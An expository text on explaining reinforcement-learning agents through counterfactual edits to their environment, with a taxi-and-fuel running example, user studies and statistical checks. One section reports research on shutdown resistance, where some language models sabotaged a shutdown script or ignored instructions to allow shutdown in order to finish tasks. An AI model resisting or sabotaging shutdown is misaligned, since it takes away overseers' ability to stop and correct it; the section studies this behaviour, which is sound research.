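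Suppose the observer expected the taxi with 6 units of fuel to fetch its passenger and drive on to the destination, which lies due east. In the simulator, the taxi runs out of fuel with 3 moves to go, and driving east fails. Four of the observer's concepts do not hold at that moment: the tank has fuel, the taxi is at the station, the passenger is waiting at the kerb, and the taxi is next to a wall.

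| Sampled state where driving east succeeds | Listed concept absent there | Left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At the station, full tank, passenger waiting | next to a wall | fuel, station, waiting |
| One square east of the station, 11 units, passenger waiting | at the station | fuel, waiting |
| On the passenger's square, 2 units, passenger aboard | passenger waiting | fuel |

The explainer reports that driving east requires fuel. After only two samples, it might have reported that the taxi can drive east only while the passenger is waiting, because the basic method returns any concept left on the list. If the classifiers make no mistakes, samples never remove a true precondition from the list, but a false one stays until a sample rules it out.

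Samples can't rule out every false candidate. If the observer's list also contained "the fuel warning light is off", that concept would be true in exactly the same samples as the fuel concept, so no sample could separate them. If the list contained the light but not the fuel, the explainer would name the light. When the samples rule out every concept, the explainer reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

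### How sure the explainer can be

To measure the remaining doubt, Sreedharan and colleagues compute the probability that a concept is a precondition. Let $q$ be this probability before sampling, and let $p$ be the share of all states in which the concept is present. They assume that a concept the action doesn't need is as common among the states where the action succeeds as it is among states in general. If the concept was present in all of $n$ independently sampled successes, repeated updating gives

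$$P(\text{precondition}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p^n}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.5. A concept that is true in half of all states reaches 99.9% after 10 successes. A concept that is nearly always true takes longer, because it will be true during most successes whether or not the action needs it. The taxi has fuel at 12 of its 13 fuel levels, so if all levels are equally common, "the tank has fuel" reaches only 69% after 10 successes and needs about 50 to reach 98%.

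Real classifiers make mistakes, so when a concept seems to be absent, Sreedharan and colleagues lower its probability and discard it only once the probability falls below a threshold. In the general form of their calculation, $p$ is the probability of the concept given the other concepts in the state. For the warning light, given that the tank has fuel, $p$ is 1, so further successes leave the light's probability unchanged, as they should, because they contain no evidence about which of the two matters. In their experiments, however, they treated the concepts as independent, so the probabilities for the light and the fuel would both approach 1 with more successes.

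### When the foil works but costs too much

If the foil reaches the goal at a higher cost than the agent's plan, the explainer looks for statements of the form "this action costs at least X in any state where this concept holds." For each action in the foil, it picks the concept that gives the highest minimum cost, then adds up these minimums. If the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan, it stops. Otherwise it tries pairs of concepts, then larger sets.

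For example, suppose the agent's plan for pushing a box costs 15, and the foil includes two pushes from pink squares. The statement "pushing from a pink square costs at least 10" implies that the foil costs at least 20, so the explainer needs no other concept to show that the foil costs more than the plan.

The explainer estimates each minimum cost as the lowest cost among its samples. If the samples miss a state where the action costs less, the estimate is too high. It can never be too low, so any error exaggerates the cost of the foil and favours the agent's plan. The probability that a cost statement is true has the same form as before, except that $p$ is now the share of all uses of the action that cost at least the stated amount.

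### Tests on two games and 100 students

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on four foils that fail in Montezuma's Revenge and on modified versions of Sokoban. The Montezuma simulator didn't report failures, so they counted an action as failed if it left the agent's state unchanged, unless the action was to do nothing, or if it took the agent into a fatal fall. In one kind of Sokoban, turning on a switch either made pushing possible or lowered its cost. In another, pushing from a pink square had a cost of 10 instead of 1.

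The researchers chose ten concepts for each Montezuma screen. For Sokoban, they had students play the game and describe what seemed to matter, and kept 18 concepts for the switch and 32 for the pink squares. Adding the opposite of each concept doubled every list. The search found the right concept or cost statement each time. The lowest probability it assigned to a right answer was 51%, for a Montezuma concept that was present in most states. That concept still ranked first because about 100 samples had eliminated the others. The right concept was on the list in every test, so the results don't show how well the method detects an incomplete vocabulary.

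Twenty graduate students compared two explanations of why a foil failed, one that named the missing precondition and one that gave only the failing action and the state. All but one found the explanation with the precondition more useful. For explanations of cost, 16 of another 20 preferred a statement about concepts to a list of what each step cost. The paper reports p-values of 0.00000001 and 0.03, but a two-sided binomial test on these counts gives about 0.00004 and 0.012. Both preferences are clear with either set of values. The students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

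A third study asked students to solve the Sokoban version in which the switch had to be on. Whenever they tried an impossible action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 students who saw the missing precondition finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who saw a heat map of where an AI agent would focus averaged 134 seconds, even though the map highlighted the switch. These averages leave out 12 people who didn't report looking at the explanation. The study shows that people learn a rule faster from a sentence than from a highlighted picture, but not that they understand an agent's plan any better, because the students were playing the game themselves.

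### Retraining the agent or running it as it is

The explainer can't delete a precondition, even a known one, from a simulator that nobody can edit. But if the simulator allows the explainer to set the state, the explainer can get the effect of relaxing the precondition by adding a unit of fuel whenever the taxi's tank is empty. The explainer then has to decide which taxi to run.

A taxi retrained in the altered environment learns that it never gets stuck, and drives straight to its passenger. A taxi that has finished training and no longer learns, called a frozen agent, still drives to the filling station when its gauge reads 6, because nothing it can observe at the start has changed.

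The opposite can also happen. In the last row of the table, the gauge always reads 3 units too high.

| Edit | First move after retraining | First move of the frozen taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The tank gains a unit whenever it is empty | towards the passenger | towards the station |
| The tank holds 9 units | towards the passenger | towards the passenger |
| The tank holds 6 units, but the gauge reads 9 | towards the station | towards the passenger |

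With the faulty gauge, a taxi whose policy is frozen runs out of fuel 3 moves short of the destination, while a retrained taxi learns to subtract 3 from the reading and refuels first.

Retraining shows whether a fact about the environment makes the behaviour worthwhile, which an observer needs to know to find the fact they missed. Running the frozen agent shows what this particular agent responds to, which matters to someone who has to predict what it will do tomorrow when the station closes.

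Finkelstein and colleagues retrain the agent, which suits their aim. But their faster searches reuse an earlier policy, and if training stops too early, the result is somewhere between the two experiments. The taxi may still visit the station because the earlier policy did, and the explainer would then reject an edit that works.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, researchers trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a small game world that never changed. They then moved, blocked or removed objects and ran the frozen agents without retraining them. In one case they removed an object that played no part in the recipe, and the agent failed. An agent retrained without that object could have learned to succeed, and an explainer would then have wrongly concluded that the original agent didn't depend on it.

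### Generating the situation the agent expected

Few methods explain what would have to change for a learning agent to act differently, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviewed more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier. The coffee-making study presents one such method. Its agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a reverse world model, which learns from the same experience played backwards and predicts the previous state from the later one.

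When a user names the action they expected, the forward model predicts where that action would have led. The reverse model then generates an image of the situation that should have come before it. The user can compare this image with the actual situation and see, for example, that the agent expected an object that is no longer there.

The researchers describe the image as a situation where the agent would have preferred the expected action. The reverse model doesn't establish this directly, because it learns which states tend to come before others from data that doesn't include the rewards. If the agent often took the action in such a situation during training, it probably would again, but an explainer with a simulator could check by placing the frozen agent in that situation and observing what it does.

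In an online study, 70 people watched four agents fail. They had to work out how someone had tampered with each agent's world and answer by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
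| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |

All four differences are statistically significant. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. But the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to a single layout, so the generated images showed roughly what the world had looked like before the tampering, and participants could find the answer by spotting what had changed. An agent trained in many layouts has no single expected world. The researchers also hoped that users could control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

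### Letting a language model choose the edits

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model guess which edits to try instead of searching for them systematically. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of vehicles in a driving simulator. The language model reads a written record of the traffic and a user's question. It can then remove a vehicle, add one, force a vehicle to take certain actions from a given moment, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each command, it reads the result and drafts an explanation. It gives its final answer after at most ten rounds.

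In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane, and the user asks why. When the language model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. When the language model instead keeps vehicle 1 and forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, vehicle 0 has to slow down. Forcing an action works like Krarup and colleagues' restrictions. AXIS needs no retraining because the vehicles' planning algorithms recompute their routes in each altered scene.

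Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. They compared its explanations with those the same language models wrote from the traffic record alone. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with one the researchers had written, and used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Without any explanation, it predicted the goal correctly 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time.

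| Language model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the AXIS draft that the same judge had rated highest for correctness and user preference combined. The models went through about five rounds on average, while the baseline apparently had only one attempt. If the judge's scores for equally good explanations varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, choosing the highest of five would add about 0.6 points, which is as large as most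 of the gains in the table. The prediction percentages fit a total of only 22 questions, so the rise from 59% to 73% amounts to three more correct answers.

Most of the models relied mainly on removing vehicles and forcing actions. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correctness score because it seldom did either. However, it also had the lowest score without AXIS, and its score rose more with AXIS than those of three of the other four models did.

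AXIS's clearest weakness was its choice of edits. In two scenes, another vehicle drove irrationally. The language models seemed to treat every vehicle as following the rules of the road, so they never tried forcing one to break them, and their explanations left out the cause. In three other scenes, a vehicle was hidden from view, and the models either failed to account for this or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. A systematic search avoids these problems as long as the right edit is on its list, but it needs far more simulations than AXIS. Nobody has yet tested AXIS's explanations on people.

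### Editing the instructions of a language-model agent

When the agent is a language model, an explainer can edit its environment by rewriting the text the model reads. Researchers have used such edits to find out why some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research reported that some models working on maths problems sabotaged a shutdown script that would have stopped them from finishing. The models may have been acting to keep themselves running, or they may have been acting to finish the task when it was unclear to them which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

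Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), an analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model had to keep requesting problems until none were left and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

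| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

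A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in the last two versions, but this one never did. Zero refusals in 1,000 independent runs put the true refusal rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs each of the last three versions. For these models in this environment, the results rule out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say the results don't rule out a milder preference for staying on.

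*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a 2026 study of how to diagnose such behaviour, describes careful edits to the prompt or environment as by far its most effective way of verifying hypotheses, but adds that it can be hard to know what an edit really changes. The instruction about precedence, for example, settles which instruction comes first, but it also makes the order to allow shutdown more forceful, which might be enough to overcome a weak wish to survive. The same edit also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to comply. Moving the shutdown to the end avoids these difficulties because it removes the conflict without changing the original instructions.

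The threat of replacement is harder to interpret, because the model may not have believed it. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions had mentioned a shutdown in advance, the figure was 89%. If the model thinks it is in a puzzle, telling it that it will be wiped may not raise the stakes.

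The result also doesn't hold for every model or wording. Palisade's strongest instruction gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer instructions in their own environment, those instructions worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The paper connects the resistance with unfinished tasks, so the disagreement is more about whether unclear instructions are enough to explain the behaviour than about survival.

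Replies to *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* raised the same question. One commenter argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but had given explicit instructions more weight. An AI that reasons this way could resist in many other situations where nobody had thought to forbid it. A co-author agreed that the model probably reasoned like this about the task it was given, but saw no evidence of a general drive that would carry over to other tasks. Both accounts predict every row of the table, so these edits can't show which is right.

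Another commenter suggested training the goal into the model instead of stating it in the instructions, so that a clearer prompt could no longer remove the conflict. The authors replied that they would expect stronger resistance in that case.

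## Checking that the explanation found is the right one

Two accounts of Gemini's behaviour fitted every version of the shutdown experiment, and more than one explanation similarly fits the taxi's behaviour. Dropping the fuel precondition and ignoring fuel consumption both send the taxi straight to its passenger, and each counts as one edit. An edit can also match an agent's behaviour by luck, either because of chance in training or because the explainer tried so many edits that one was bound to fit.

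### Questions that separate tied edits

To separate two tied edits, the explainer needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. If one edit removes the taxi's fuel precondition and the other removes its fuel consumption, a taxi with an empty tank can move only under the first. The explainer therefore asks the observer whether a taxi with an empty tank could drive to the passenger. An observer who says yes didn't know that taxis need fuel.

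An observer who says no did know, but may have thought either that driving uses no fuel or that this taxi had more in its tank. We can tell which by asking whether a taxi with a full tank of 12 units could drive 20 moves without refuelling.

| Observer's mistake | Can it drive with an empty tank? | Can it drive 20 moves on a full tank? |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know that taxis need fuel | yes | yes |
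| Thought that driving uses no fuel | no | yes |
| Thought the tank held at least 9 units | no | no |

If the observer answers yes and then no, none of the three explanations fits. Asking about an empty tank may also make an observer think of fuel for the first time. The explainer can reduce this risk by showing the whole dashboard and asking what the taxi will do.

*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes how a robot can generate such questions. The example is again the Fetch robot, which has to find out whether a human teammate knows that driving requires a tucked arm and a crouch. If the robot asked for a plan to reach another room, a teammate who knew both requirements would give the same shortest plan as one who knew only about the arm, because tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

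Grover and colleagues therefore isolate one rule at a time. They ask the teammate about a situation where the disputed condition is false but every other condition the teammate might have in mind is true. For example, if the robot is already crouching but its arm is out, can it drive straight to the other room? If the teammate says no, the reason must be that the arm is out.

Ten uncertain rules allow 1,024 possible models of the teammate, but this method needs at most ten questions. In tests on two planning domains with ten such rules, the program needed an average of 9.3 questions in one and 9.4 in the other. In about half the questions, it gave a complete plan and asked only whether the plan would work. The tests used simulated teammates, and the method assumes that people plan optimally, but a real person might also answer "no" because of a mistake in reasoning.

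An explainer can also use a planner to choose which question to ask. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) does this to learn the rules an unfamiliar agent follows. Its program runs two candidate models side by side from the same starting state. The planner's goal is to reach a point where only one model allows the next action, or where the models give different values for a fact. For the two fuel edits, starting with an empty tank, the plan is a single move.

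Verma and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if no starting state and plan can distinguish them, and they keep both. For example, removing a wall would be equivalent to fitting it with a gate that always stands open. The explainer can then give whichever explanation is easier to understand.

### Retraining in the unedited world

The search usually trains the actor once in each edited model. Suppose a taxi retrained in the unedited world would head for the passenger in 2 runs out of 10, because training involves chance. An edit that makes no difference would then have a 20% chance of passing.

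To check for this, the explainer retrains the actor several times in both worlds, with the same amount of training and the same starting policy. Suppose the taxi takes the expected action in 9 of 10 edited runs and 2 of 10 unedited runs. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit has no effect. In total, 11 of the 20 runs produced the expected action, so

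$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{9}\binom{9}{1} + \binom{11}{10}\binom{9}{0}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1012}{184756} \approx 0.0055$$

The factor of 2 covers equally large differences in the other direction. Training noise probably doesn't explain this result. Three runs in each world would be too few, because even 3 out of 3 against 0 out of 3 gives a p-value of 0.1.

The unedited runs can also show that there is nothing to explain. If the taxi had headed for the passenger in 8 of them, the trip to the filling station would probably have been an accident of training, and no fact about the town would account for it.

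Training noise can be large in agents that use neural networks. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often such agents changed their preferred action while learning to play Atari games. In a typical run of DQN, one of the algorithms that Finkelstein and colleagues used, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states after a single update. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, it still changed in about 5%. More than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, had estimated that a 10% change would take a median of 1,000 updates.

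If an expectation covers five states and each has an independent 5% chance of changing with one more update, the chance that at least one changes is about 23%. The same edit could pass or fail depending on exactly when training stopped. The problem should be smaller for agents that keep a separate value for each state. When Schaul and colleagues ran classic planning methods on toy problems, the preferred action in each state changed about once over the whole run, compared with about a million times for DQN on Atari.

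Separate training runs can differ even more. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes with three training runs each. The measured effect averaged about 0.03 under the first scheme and 0.08 under the second, but runs under the first ranged from −0.07 to 0.11. With only one run per scheme, either scheme could have appeared to have the larger effect.

At 600,000 episodes per run, ten runs in each of the two worlds would take 12 million episodes, so the explainer would do this only for the edit that the search returned. The run in which that edit passed shouldn't count, since the explainer chose the edit because it passed. Starting all the runs from one earlier policy is risky, because they would share its quirks.

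### Allowing for the number of edits tried

If the search can combine up to three of 20 edits, it has 1,351 models to test. Suppose each model has a 1/4 probability of matching the expectation by chance in any one covered state, independently of the other states. Then the expected number of models that match in all $k$ covered states by chance is $1351 \times (1/4)^k$.

| States covered | False matches with up to three edits | False matches with at most one edit |
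|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 |

These numbers are only an illustration. Most irrelevant edits leave the taxi's behaviour unchanged, so they would not match. But a taxi that starts towards its passenger will usually keep going, so five states along one street may provide little more evidence than one. The table does show why a match with one edit is better evidence than a match with three. Of the 1,351 models, 1,140 combine three edits, and they account for most of the false matches.

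The explainer can also keep some expectations out of the search. If the observer states ten, the search can use five and the explainer can check the result on the other five. Under the same assumptions, a false match would pass this check about one time in 1,000. The expectations held out for the check should come from different parts of the town, or they will test almost the same thing again.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar error in brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness, and recommends running them on networks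 with random weights to see whether they still find an explanation.

For the taxi, the equivalent would be to run the search on expectations that nobody has. If it can explain 60% of them, explaining a real observer's expectation is weak evidence that the explanation is right. If the false expectations are random actions, most will be absurd and the search will rarely explain them, which makes its success on real expectations look more impressive than it is. Expectations taken from a different town, but possible in this one, would be a fairer comparison.

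### Predicting the agent in new situations

An explanation can pass all these checks and still not help the person who asked. The explainer can test whether it helps by stating the missing fact and asking the observer to predict what the agent will do in new situations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what will happen when the input changes. The taxi's observer has already seen one trip, so asking what the taxi would do if that trip were changed is a test of counterfactual simulation.

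Suppose the explainer says that taxis need fuel, then asks an observer to predict whether the taxi will refuel first on each of four trips. Three trips start with 8, 9 and 12 units in the tank, and the fourth starts with 6 units but has a destination only 2 moves beyond the passenger. The taxi refuels first only in the 8-unit case, so an observer who has concluded that taxis refuel before every trip will get the other three wrong. An observer who doesn't know that each move burns 1 unit can't tell that 9 units are enough and 8 are not, so the explainer should have mentioned the burn rate too.

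If the observer's predictions don't improve, they may already have known about fuel and missed only the sum.

The explainer needs to compare these predictions with those of observers who heard nothing, or who heard about the wall instead. If the only choices are the station and the passenger, someone who guesses will be right half the time, and has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 trips right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used 20 test cases in a study of an AI classifier and hid the classifier's decision so that participants couldn't read it off. The paper treats prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

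Prediction tests can easily be too lenient. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted the action again. Explanations from the paper's method multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4 to 18, depending on the comparison. But an explanation can help people predict the action in the situation it describes without helping them in other situations. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that this kind of test can't include explanations that mention the next action. It suggests asking about the agent's goal for the next few actions instead. For the taxi, the question could be whether it will refuel before it picks up the passenger.

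An explanation can also make predictions worse. For example, a passenger who has just heard an explanation about fuel might expect a stop at the station even on a short trip with a full tank. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without explanations, so lower accuracy with explanations means that they were misleading.

### What a match leaves open

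When the agent's behaviour in the edited model matches what the observer expected, the match shows that the edit is sufficient to produce that behaviour. It doesn't show that the observer was unaware of the fact the edit changed, or that the agent acted because of that fact.

The agent's reason for acting is especially hard to establish from its behaviour. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but differed internally, for example in which features of the situation influenced their choices. Two taxis could make the same trip to the filling station, one relying mostly on its fuel gauge and the other on its location.

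A fact can also be a cause of an action even though removing it alone doesn't change the action. Suppose the taxi must collect a parcel at the station before it may pick up the passenger, and it also needs fuel from the station. If the explainer drops either requirement alone, the taxi still goes to the station, so the search returns an explanation that drops both. This reasonably accounts for the observer's surprise, since an observer who knew of either requirement would have expected the detour. Each requirement may still have been a cause by itself.

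Philosophers and computer scientists call what brought about a particular event its "actual cause". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a definition based on work by Halpern and Pearl: a cause is a set of variables with their actual values, such that the event would not have occurred in some alternative situation where those values were different. The alternative may change other things too. For example, if the parcel were somewhere else, dropping the need for fuel would change the taxi's route, so the need for fuel can count as a cause.

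This allowance can give surprising results, as in an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), where one agent's use of an antidote counts as a cause of the outcome under the contingency that another agent used poison. Which facts count as causes therefore depends on which alternatives the definition allows, and a search for the smallest successful set of edits doesn't determine which alternatives to allow.

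*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) comes closer to the agent's own reason by building a causal model of the computation that solves the MDP. A program can then trace an action back to the states, rewards or probabilities that led to it. But this gives the agent's reason only if the agent carried out that computation, which a taxi that learned its route through trial and error, for example, did not do.

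Answering the observer's question arguably doesn't require knowing how the agent works internally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model, which people should judge by how well it helps them predict and control the system. Suppose the observer's answers about an empty tank fit the fuel explanation, and hearing about fuel lets the observer predict new trips. The explainer then has good evidence of what the observer got wrong and what the taxi's behaviour depends on.

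The reply works for the passenger, and new situations can expose some wrong accounts of the agent. For example, a taxi that refuels whenever its tank is half full or less will do so before a very short trip, which will surprise an observer who thinks it plans ahead. But the reply doesn't help an engineer who wants to use the taxi in another town. Gross and colleagues found that combining several policies with identical behaviour made an agent more robust to changed conditions than any one of them. That could happen only if the policies sometimes chose different actions once conditions changed. The engineer therefore has to test the agent under the new conditions or examine how it works inside.

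### Asking what would have happened in one episode

People may also ask what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a delivery robot has a 20% chance of falling when it crosses a bridge fast and a 10% chance when it crosses slowly. On Tuesday it crossed fast and fell. Would it have fallen if it had gone slowly?

An explainer who slows the robot in the model and reruns it gets a 10% chance of a fall. That is the right answer for slow crossings in general, but it ignores what the fall reveals about the chance events on Tuesday, which may have included a gust of wind. A counterfactual about Tuesday's crossing keeps those events the same and changes only the speed.

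The MDP doesn't contain enough information to do this, as *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) points out. The MDP gives the chance of a fall at each speed, but not whether the same conditions cause both falls. Three different causal models fit the robot's probabilities equally well.

| How chance works on the bridge | Chance of a fall at low speed, given the fall at high speed |
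|---|---|
| Every gust that topples a slow robot also topples a fast one | 50% |
| Falls at the two speeds are independent | 10% |
| No conditions topple the robot at both speeds | 0% |

Under the first model, gusts strong enough to topple a fast robot occur 20% of the time, and half of them would topple a slow one too. Ordinary crossings can't show which model is right, however many we observe, because the robot never crosses at both speeds in the same conditions.

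Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore calculate a range that covers every compatible causal model. They add two assumptions to keep the range from becoming too wide. One is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. For the robot, this rules out probabilities below 10%, leaving 10% to 50%. In a separate example, they show that the best policy after one observed step can differ from the best policy in general.

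Such methods can also look for better decisions in hindsight. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) search for the fewest changes to the agent's recorded actions that would have led to a better outcome, allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities. The result shows what the agent could have done differently on that occasion, whereas a model edit identifies a feature of the environment that the agent's choice depends on.

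An action can be the better choice on average and still turn out worse on a particular day, as when a robot sensibly takes the road on a day when the bridge would have held. The taxi's environment is deterministic, so there are no random outcomes to hold fixed. If the explainer changes one of the taxi's actions and reruns the model from the same point, the result is exactly what would have happened.
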